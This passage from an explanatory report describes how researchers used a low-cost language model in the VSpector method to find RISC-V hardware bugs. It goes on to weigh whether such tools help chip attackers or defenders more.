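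With VSpector, Jia and colleagues found 73 real bugs using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. The model split the RISC-V specification into thousands of separate rules and looked for code that broke each one. It flagged 1,083 possible violations and kept 217 after re-examining them. The researchers confirmed 148 of these by hand and traced them to the 73 bugs. The AI cost $909 in total. When the researchers gave the model a whole section of the specification at a time, it found fewer than half of the same bugs, so how the work is divided can matter a great deal.

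### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Anyone who has a chip's RTL can run the same search, either to fix the chip or to attack it. For most commercial chips, only the manufacturer and its partners have the RTL, which gives defenders an advantage. AI companies also have far less hardware code than software code to train on. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) estimates that open hardware is about ten thousand times scarcer than open software, and reports that AI had not yet found any notable hardware vulnerability. Arteris sells verification tools and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, which makes its report that AI had found none somewhat more credible, though it covers only flaws that have been made public.

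Arteris expects AI to help attackers with slower work that does not require RTL, such as reading documentation, writing fuzzers and trying many variations of an attack. The public count of hardware vulnerabilities was already rising before these tools matured, from 2 in 2015 to 115 in 2020 and 566 in 2025. Part of that rise came from many more people looking for vulnerabilities after 2018, when researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors.

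Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but timing matters a lot. By the time Jia and colleagues published, developers had fixed 19 of the 42 new bugs VSpector found and confirmed another 11. Those fixes protect future chips, but any chip already made from the older code still has the bugs, which are now publicly listed.

Manufacturers gain most from simulation and attack-testing tools if they run them before tape-out. Once chips have been sold, better tools for finding flaws help attackers more than manufacturers if those flaws can't be patched.
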